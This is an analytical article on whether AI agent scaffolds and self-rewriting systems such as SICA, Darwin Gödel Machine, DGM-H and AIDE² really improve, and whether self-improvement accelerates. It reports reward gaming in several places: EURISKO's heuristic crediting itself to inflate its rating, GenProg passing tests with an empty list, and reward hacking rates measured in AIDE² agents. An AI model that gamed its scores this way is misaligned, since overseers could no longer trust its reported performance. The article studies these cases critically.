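Gideoni and colleagues measured this effect in searches for better reasoning scaffolds. A scaffold was a program that called GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, up to ten times to answer a question from the AIME mathematics competition. The researchers compared independent sampling, ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, an older system in which a language model designs agents. Each search tested between 50 and 90 scaffolds and chose the one that scored highest on the 30 questions from 2024, each asked three times. The researchers held out the 2025 questions for testing.

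They also tested majority voting, which needs no search. It asks the model the same question five or ten times and gives the most common answer. On the 2025 questions, it beat the scaffolds from all three searches. The scaffolds' accuracy had fallen by more than 10% between the two years, while majority voting's had fallen by about 5%.

The 2025 questions may have been harder, and the model may have seen the 2024 questions in training, but both would also affect majority voting, so they don't fully explain the larger drop. When Gideoni and colleagues scored the chosen scaffolds on the 2024 questions ten times instead of three, accuracy was lower than during the searches. This is direct evidence that the searches had partly selected for luck. The extra scoring also removed independent sampling's apparent lead over ShinkaEvolve. The mathematical problems on which the researchers compared these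 two methods had no such noise, because a computer can calculate exactly how good a packing of circles is.

Independent sampling found a more accurate scaffold when the researchers rescored the most promising candidates before choosing among them. The new scaffold beat all the earlier ones and did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. That is still a modest achievement, because a ten-answer vote stays within the ten calls allowed to every scaffold, and a person can write one in a few lines of code.

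In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) tested SICA, a system that changes its own scaffold, the code that agents run on. In each round, the best agent so far edits this code, and the new version is scored on a set of tests. Accuracy counts for half of the score, and cost and speed for a quarter each. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, SICA's success rate on 50 real software problems rose from 17% to 53%.

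Scores on the same 50 problems helped determine which agent would make the next edit, so this isn't a held-out result. The scores were also noisy, falling from 44% to 27% in one round and rising to 53% in the next. Still, luck is unlikely to explain a 36-point increase. Much of the early gain came from speed. The first agent had to rewrite a whole file to change one line, and it had only five minutes per problem, so better editing tools let later agents finish more of the work. These tools made SICA more useful but didn't necessarily improve its reasoning.

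In a separate run, Robeyns and colleagues tested reasoning more directly with AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. SICA could pass questions to the reasoning model o3-mini, which scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA when working alone at its highest effort setting. SICA averaged 76% across the two tests, so the scaffold added nothing to what its best model could already do. Over several rounds, SICA added tools such as a symbolic calculator and a checker for mathematical answers, but its scores improved only slightly.

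In the records, the main agent often just handed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added steps interrupted the model's own reasoning and made it worse. The high starting scores also left limited room for improvement, and SICA could change the code around the models but not the models themselves. Both experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so neither shows what a search could achieve with a current one.

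### Making scores harder to exploit

Held-out tests are the most important remedy, but they become less reliable when they are used to select agents. If a researcher picks the best of 100 agents by their held-out scores, the test has become part of the search, and the winner's score is too high for the reasons given above. The final measurement then needs a fresh set of questions, which also has to stay out of the instructions that guide the search. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the prompt that asks for an improvement in an agent's general coding ability includes the log of a task the agent failed and the private tests for that task. The resulting changes may well be useful, but only tasks that never appeared in such prompts can show whether the changes are general.

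Repeated scoring reduces the effect of luck, but it can take many runs. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that measuring accuracy on the 2025 AIME to within a standard deviation of half a percentage point would require asking each question more than 60 times. They suggest scoring every candidate roughly, then scoring only the top fifth more thoroughly, which takes about half as much work as scoring them all thoroughly. For final results, they recommend at least 300 answers per method.

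Narrow tricks raise a score less when the tasks are varied. SICA, for example, wrote a tool for finding definitions in code that may have exploited the fact that most of its test programs were in Python. Such a tool would have helped less on tests in ten programming languages. But a good average over varied tasks can still hide a serious weakness. One alternative, lexicase selection, goes through the tasks one at a time in random order and, at each task, keeps only the best of the candidates still left. A candidate that is excellent at one rare skill can survive this even if its average is poor.

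Checking answers by machine is the best protection against bluffing, provided the check covers everything that matters. When researchers used GenProg to repair a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg passed them by making the program always return an empty list. A complete check would also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step, so a persuasive but invalid argument is rejected. People still have to make sure the formal statement matches what they meant, and nobody has an equivalent checker for a legal argument or a medical diagnosis.

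### Can a narrow score produce general skills?

Advocates of search can reply that selecting for a score can produce general reasoning even if the score does not measure it. Natural selection rewarded only reproduction, yet it led to brains that can do algebra. Language models can write programs and prove theorems, although their basic training rewards only the prediction of text.

Both examples are convincing, but in each, a narrow score covered extremely varied tasks. Predicting the next word of a proof, a recipe and a court judgment takes different knowledge, so no single trick can raise the score very far. A benchmark of 30 competition questions puts much less pressure on a search to find general methods.

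Improvements sometimes carry over to new tasks. The final agent from Srikanth and colleagues' eight-day experiment did well on four benchmarks that were not used for selection. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), a language model rewrote its own scaffold for playing text-based games, with a separate scaffold for each kind of task. On two groups of levels from a puzzle game, the evolved scaffolds reached 98% and 100% on levels the search had not used. These were the best results on those levels, so they may include some luck.

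The evolved scaffolds also made 15 to 39 percentage points more progress than the original in most of the other games, but they were tested on the same tasks the search had used. Rewriting the scaffold brought no improvement in a harder game that was beyond the model's abilities. Zhou concludes that a scaffold cannot make up for what the underlying model lacks, and that a search needs informative feedback. New levels of the same game are a much easier test of generality than a different kind of problem.

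A more convincing experiment would select agents only on programming tasks, then freeze them and test them on tasks far from programming, such as proving theorems, planning laboratory experiments and finding errors in contracts. People outside the research team would write these test tasks after the search ended. Every agent would use the same language model and the same amount of computing per question, and the comparison would include the original agent and a majority vote. The researchers would also need to repeat the whole search several times, since one successful run could be a fluke.

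To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 55%, the final test would need about 1,600 questions per agent if the two versions answered different questions, and somewhat fewer if they answered the same ones. Comparing agents selected by score with agents chosen at random from the same search would show whether selection had helped or whether any rewritten agent would have done as well.

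A narrow score would have produced a more general skill if the selected agents beat all these rivals on the distant tasks, and if the agents that improved most at programming also improved most elsewhere. But the gains might shrink as the tasks become less like programming, just as the speed-up of the DNA program Bowtie2 shrank on longer sequences. The search would then need good scores for many more kinds of reasoning.

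## Does a search that improves itself keep improving faster?

A search can produce a better search, which can then look for a better one still. The gains don't have to speed up, however, because the easiest improvements usually come first. Suppose the first round raises a score by g points, and every later round adds r times as much as the round before. If r is below 1, the total gain never exceeds

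g / (1 − r).

If the first round of self-improvement gains g = 4 points and each later round gains r = 0.5 times as much as the one before, the gains are 4, 2, 1 and so on, and their total never exceeds 8 points. The gains grow only if r is above 1, so a system can improve itself for many rounds without accelerating.

### Attempts before language models

Evolution strategies adjust their own step sizes during a run, but by a fixed rule. In 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber, then a student in Munich, proposed a form of genetic programming in which the variation operators would be programs too, so evolution could also change them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, counts this as early work on concrete algorithms for self-improvement.

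The number of evaluations needed rises steeply with each level. If scoring one variation operator takes 1,000 evaluations, and scoring a program that changes operators means scoring 1,000 operators, then scoring that program once takes a million evaluations.

In the 1990s Schmidhuber and colleagues added a test that undoes changes unless they are followed by faster progress. Let R(t) be the total reward a system has earned by time t. If it changed itself at times v₁ and v₂, it keeps both changes only if

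R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(v₁))/(t − v₁) < (R(t) − R(v₂))/(t − v₂).

Suppose a system has earned 100 points in 100 hours, or 1 point per hour. Since its first change, at hour 40, it has earned 80 points, or 1.33 per hour. Since its second, at hour 80, it has earned 25, or 1.25 per hour. The first change passes and the second fails, so the system undoes the second. The test checks directly for acceleration, but it can't identify the cause. If the tasks had become easier after hour 80, a useless change might have passed.

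Douglas Lenat's first program at Stanford, the Automated Mathematician, used heuristics to propose and judge mathematical concepts. Its successor, EURISKO, stored the heuristics in the same form as the concepts, so heuristics could edit other heuristics. For example, one heuristic could produce a narrower version of another that seldom helped.

In 1981 Lenat used EURISKO to design a fleet for a national tournament of the war game *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*. The fleet won, and a new one won the following year under changed rules. These wins are evidence of good fleet design, but they don't show that EURISKO got better at improving its heuristics.

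EURISKO rated the worth of each heuristic, and one new heuristic soon had almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. A heuristic could also have altered any safeguard written in code that heuristics could edit, so Lenat prevented them from editing a small part of the program.

Lenat also did much of the selecting by hand, and estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the first win and EURISKO 40%. According to Ren and colleagues, Schmidhuber pointed out in 1987 that the program's success depended heavily on a user who interpreted its results and removed unproductive heuristics.

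Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, published in 2003, can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that it can expect more reward by making the change now than by continuing to search. It searches for these proofs while doing its ordinary work, and it can rewrite the proof search too. Each proof starts from axioms that describe the machine, its surroundings and its goal. Because the comparison allows for better rewrites that the machine might find later, a proved rewrite can't trap it in the way a local optimum traps a hill climber. But such proofs are generally impractical, as Srikanth and colleagues note. Better theorem provers alone wouldn't solve this, because nobody can write axioms from which to predict accurately how a new prompt will affect an agent's work on future software bugs. Later systems therefore test their changes instead of proving that they will help.

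### Agents that rewrite their own code

STOP, a system from 2023, starts with a short program called an improver, which prompts a language model for better versions of another program and returns the best one. STOP then runs the improver on the improver's own code and scores each new version by the quality of the programs it produces. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) lists simulated annealing and genetic algorithms among the strategies STOP found, although both were probably in the language model's training data.

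The same loop can make a system better or worse, depending on the model that writes the changes. With GPT-4, the rewritten improvers did better than the original, but with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average performance fell as the rounds went on.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents, each of which can rewrite its own code. It repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
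2. Examine the parent's code and test results, and write an instruction for one improvement.
3. Have the parent carry out the instruction on a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming problems, and add it to the archive if it still works.

Choosing only the best agent would soon narrow the search. The system in *Hyperagents*, which uses a rule similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, gives each agent the weight

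w = [1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − m)))] · [1 / (1 + n)].

Here α is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores, and n is the number of working children the agent has. If m is 0.40, an agent that scores 0.40 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that scores 0.30 and has no children gets 0.27, so the search is almost three times as likely to choose the lower-scoring agent.

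The Darwin Gödel Machine's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. It rose from 14.2% to 30.7% in 80 rounds on Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages. These gains could in principle compound, because editing an agent is itself a programming task.

However, the developers of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, also from 2025, found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Their system therefore judges a possible parent by its whole family. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, give the rule. The search counts the successes S and failures F of the agent and all its descendants, and draws a random number from a distribution with the average

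(1 + S) / (2 + S + F).

The search then expands the agent with the highest draw. Suppose one agent has solved 6 of 10 problems and its descendants 20 of 50, while another has solved 4 of 10 and its descendants 30 of 50. Their draws average 0.44 and 0.56, so the search will usually choose the second agent, although the first is better at solving the problems itself.

Testing accounts for most of the cost. Fu and colleagues put the cost of such a search on SWE-bench at more than $22,000. In their system, SIFT, writing a change cost about 12 cents, but testing the new agent on 50 Polyglot problems cost $6. SIFT therefore uses a language model to compare the new agent's code with that of up to ten earlier agents, at about 4 cents per comparison, and tests the most promising agents first.

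Starting from the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent, SIFT reached 35.1% on Polyglot in 30 rounds, and three repeat runs ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. SIFT used a different language model to write the changes, so the search method may not account for all of the result. People designed the improvements to the search procedure that distinguish SIFT and the Huxley-Gödel Machine from the Darwin Gödel Machine, and none of the systems made such improvements itself.

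### When an accelerating score is misleading

Liu and colleagues also improved the procedure by hand. Their system can show the language model how one agent failed on two problems, or how two agents handled the same problem. It raised the Polyglot score of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. The same scaffold reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

These are very large gains, but a score's growth can be a poor measure of whether improvement is accelerating. Liu and colleagues analyse a simplified agent with L features, of which d are still wrong. Each problem depends on k of the features, and the agent solves it only if all k are right. Its expected score is therefore

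((L − d)/L)ᵏ.

Suppose there are 100 features, each problem depends on five, and the search corrects ten features in every round:

| Round | Features still wrong | Score | Gain in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 3% | |
| 1 | 40 | 8% | 5 points |
| 2 | 30 | 17% | 9 points |
| 3 | 20 | 33% | 16 points |
| 4 | 10 | 59% | 26 points |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 41 points |

The gains grow every time even though the search corrects faults at a constant rate, so problems with several requirements can make steady progress look like an explosion. The opposite error is possible near the top of a scale, because an agent at 93.3% can gain at most 6.7 more points, however good its improver becomes.

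### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can rewrite themselves, but people wrote the part that determines what to improve, and that part never changes. The system was designed for programming, where an agent that gets better at its task may also get better at editing its own code. Getting better at writing poetry would not help an agent edit its code.

*Hyperagents* describes DGM-H, a system that combines the part that does the tasks and the part that makes improvements in one program. The agent can edit all of it. The first improver is very simple. It has a prompt to modify any part of the code, and it can run commands, edit files and read earlier test results.

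The researchers tested DGM-H on two tasks at once. In one, agents predicted whether conferences had accepted or rejected research papers. In the other, they wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The search rewarded walking forward, but the final test was to raise the robot's body as high as possible. These are the median test scores from five runs of 100 rounds each:

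| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any search | 0 | 0.060 |
| Full DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| DGM-H with the first improver throughout | 0 | 0.213 |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by people to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The full version of DGM-H did significantly better than the versions without an editable improver or an archive. Its lead over the version that people had adapted could be chance, but DGM-H didn't need people to adapt it, which is useful even if it performs no better.

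The scores of zero make the search look more successful than it was. The first agent scored zero on the paper decisions because the marking program couldn't read the format of its answers. Judging by the agents' own records, conferences had accepted about half the papers, so random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. Much of the rise from 0 to 0.710 therefore required no skill at judging papers. The zeros in the other rows almost certainly have the same cause, so the comparison partly measures how reliably each version corrected the format.

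To measure the improver separately, the researchers froze it and let it generate 50 new agents. Its score, called imp@50, is the gain in test performance from the starting agent to the best new one. They took agents from the runs on papers and robots and used them on a new task, marking solutions to olympiad problems:

| Taken from the earlier runs | imp@50 on olympiad marking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
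| Only the part that does the tasks | 0.100 |
| Only the improver | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

This is the best evidence so far that a system can develop an improver that works in a new field. Nearly all the benefit came from the improver, which had gained tools for tracking scores and storing conclusions. One stored conclusion was that an earlier agent rejected too many papers, a later one was better balanced but less accurate, and the two should be combined.

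But the olympiad agents also started at zero because of the format, so a competent improver could make a large gain just by correcting the format. When the researchers started from ProofAutoGrader, a working marking program written by people, 200 rounds raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601, a gain of four points rather than 63.

The test of compounding was less encouraging. The researchers let the improver keep changing itself for 200 rounds of olympiad marking. Runs that began with an improver from the earlier tasks improved faster at first. They reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began with the simple improver, a difference that could be chance. The frozen improver had already reached 0.630 in 50 rounds, so there is little sign of acceleration after that. The researchers say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

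### Eight days of rewriting a research agent

AIDE², the system used in Srikanth and colleagues' eight-day experiment, is a more demanding test because its first agent already worked. In its inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code within a fixed budget. In its outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent.

The tasks covered machine learning, difficult planning problems and scaffold design. The research agent could see scores on public data while working, but the outer loop graded it on private data, which made it harder to succeed by exploiting the visible score. Every version had the same budget for each task.

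Five of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first half of the run (rounds 2, 6, 28, 39 and 47) and two in the second (rounds 63 and 85). Two other complete runs produced only two and four accepted rewrites. These numbers are too small to prove that progress slowed, but they show no sign that it sped up. The agent from round 47 also did better than the final agent on two of the four held-out benchmarks.

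The search improved a metaheuristic, among other things. The first research agent always worked on its highest-scoring program, much like a hill climber. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, such as rewriting the program aggressively or keeping it simple and robust. It usually chooses a strategy based on past results, plus a bonus for strategies it has tried less often. Every five steps, it also takes the best program so far and develops it with a different strategy. Like many metaheuristics, it balances refining good candidates with exploring new ones.

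The final agent also stopped putting the whole history of its work into every prompt. On the held-out benchmarks, this made typical prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter, which left more of the budget for further attempts.

One change, a rule for avoiding lucky high scores, never affected which program the agent chose on the held-out tasks, because it left the candidates in the same order. Another change repaired a scoring program that failed on all its test cases whenever one case failed. The repair was legitimate, but it may account for some of the rise from 0.703 to 0.778, so the gains on held-out benchmarks are better evidence that the agent had improved.

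One held-out test, in which agents wrote faster code for graphics processors, also measured cheating. The researchers checked whether the gains survived when the code became part of a larger program. The share of cases they classed as reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, compared with 39% for the agent that engineers had built. With only 38 cases, the last agent's advantage is about nine cases over the first agent and about three over the engineers' agent, so only the improvement over the first agent is at all persuasive.

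### The ignition test

The engineers' agent did all the rewriting, so none of this shows that AIDE² produced a better improver. To test whether it did, Srikanth and colleagues put an evolved agent in charge of the outer loop. They call this the ignition test because they expect self-improvement to accelerate only if the new agent runs the loop better than the agent that produced it.

They used the agent from round 47. In one set of runs, it did the rewriting, and in the other, the engineers' agent did. Both sets began by improving the same research agent, also the one from round 47. Each had three runs of 50 rounds:

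| Agent in charge of rewriting | Average final grade | Rounds to reach roughly the final level |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved agent | 0.780 | about 20 |
| Engineers' agent | 0.782 | about 40 |

The final grades are practically equal. If the evolved agent had been a much better improver, its runs would probably have ended with higher grades, unless both sets of runs had reached a limit. The evolved agent may have reached its final grades in half the time, which would be an important advantage, but three runs on each side are too few to be confident of this. With so few runs, a difference in averages has to be about 2.3 times the typical variation between runs to pass the usual test of significance. Srikanth and colleagues rightly call the result inconclusive.

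Even a tie is notable, because engineers had spent two years developing their agent and an eight-day search found one that showed no obvious disadvantage in the same role. But the search built on years of human work, since it started from a simplified version of an existing agent and used the engineers' agent to propose changes. For gains to compound, the evolved agent would have to do better than the engineers' agent, and the next agent would have to do better than the evolved one.

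The tie could also have occurred because the chosen language model limits what any scaffold can do. Both improvers would then eventually reach the same grade and could differ only in speed. A better experiment would start from several weaker research agents and measure how much money each improver spends to reach a fixed score on held-out tasks. It would need about 17 runs per improver to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the typical variation between runs. The original 99 rewrites took eight days, so each run of 50 rounds might take about four. The experiment would still test only one step of a possible chain of improvements.

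Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, ran a similar test with a simulated robot arm. A language model controls the arm by following written rules and facts. In a separate role, a language model analyzes failures and revises those rules and facts. The method for revising them is also text that the system can rewrite.

After each of five separate runs, the new rules and facts let the robot pass between 18 and 42 more of the 99 held-out tests than at the start. Most of the gain came from making fewer requests to the language model, since each test allowed only 14. The gain didn't carry over to the one other model tried.

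Improving the method was harder. In the first attempt, the system filled its method with operating instructions for this particular robot. Yang and Xu then added a check that rejected anything specific to the robot, and the system accepted one new method. In fresh runs, the new method led to higher scores on held-out tasks, but three runs per method were again too few to establish an advantage. Robots using the new method's rules also touched the table in two tests, which never happened with the original method's rules. The new method therefore failed a safety condition that Yang and Xu had set in advance.

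In these two experiments, the systems clearly got better at their tasks, but the evidence that they got better at improving was inconclusive. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* similarly finds that, in the wider field, systems have in limited settings improved how they produce later changes, but no study has established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### What stays fixed

Each of these systems can change only part of itself:

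| System | What it can rewrite | What people keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's own code | The language model, the tests, the choice of parents and the part that writes improvement instructions |
| DGM-H | The code for doing tasks and for making improvements | The language model, the tests, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
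| AIDE² | The research agent's code | The language models, the tasks, the budgets, the rule for accepting rewrites and, in the main run, the agent that does the rewriting |
| Yang and Xu's robot agent | Rules, facts and the method for writing them | The language models, the tests, the safety conditions and the limit on requests |

Some of these limits exist for good reasons. If an agent could edit its own tests, it could raise its score without improving, as EURISKO's heuristic did. Fixed tests and budgets also let researchers compare one version with another. *Hyperagents* points out that every real system has some fixed boundary, even if it is only the hardware.

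The most important limit is that the language model stays fixed. It writes the changes and does most of the reasoning in the finished agent, so the loop never improves the component it depends on most. A better scaffold can use more of the model's abilities, and the rise from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot shows how much this can help. But further gains are likely to shrink once the scaffold uses the model well. STOP's losses with weaker models also suggest that the model's quality affects whether the loop works at all.

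In principle, a search could train a new model in every round. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the model as a slower but more stable way to consolidate what a system has learned, and changes to the scaffold as faster and easier to reverse. Cost is a major obstacle. AIDE² tested 99 rewrites and accepted seven. If each rewrite changed how a large model was trained, a similar search might need 99 training runs. Researchers could test ideas on small models first, but an improvement to a small model doesn't always work on a large one.

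### Google's reports of AI speeding up its own development

AI companies improve the models themselves, and they increasingly use AI to do it. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a Google safety report from October 2026, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the work as a whole.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab had released four Gemini 4 models since October. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already controlled part of the computing used to develop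 future versions of Gemini and ran experiments with it. Kavukcuoglu acknowledged that the lab was still far from having AI develop successive models without people.

These statements are compatible. AI can make a valuable contribution without greatly speeding up the whole process, because the remaining human work limits the overall speed. If agents do 30% of the work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the project takes 73% of the original time, making it about 1.37 times as fast. Even if the agents did their share instantly, the project would be at most 1.43 times as fast. The effect could also have grown between October and late November.

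The October finding is stronger evidence about acceleration because it comes from a formal assessment of whether acceleration is happening. Kavukcuoglu's statements are more recent, but Google hasn't disclosed how much of the computing the agents control or how much of the gain came from automated research. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether each generation of Gemini speeds up the next by more than the previous generation did.

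Google also uses the term "recursive self-improvement" in the broad sense, for AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors. Little of this is known to be metaheuristic search. An agent that reads results, forms a hypothesis and runs an experiment works much as a human researcher would, and most of its ability comes from a model trained by gradient descent. The clearest known contribution from search is AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time. If search cut training time by another 1% for each new generation of models, training the tenth would still take about 90% of the original time.
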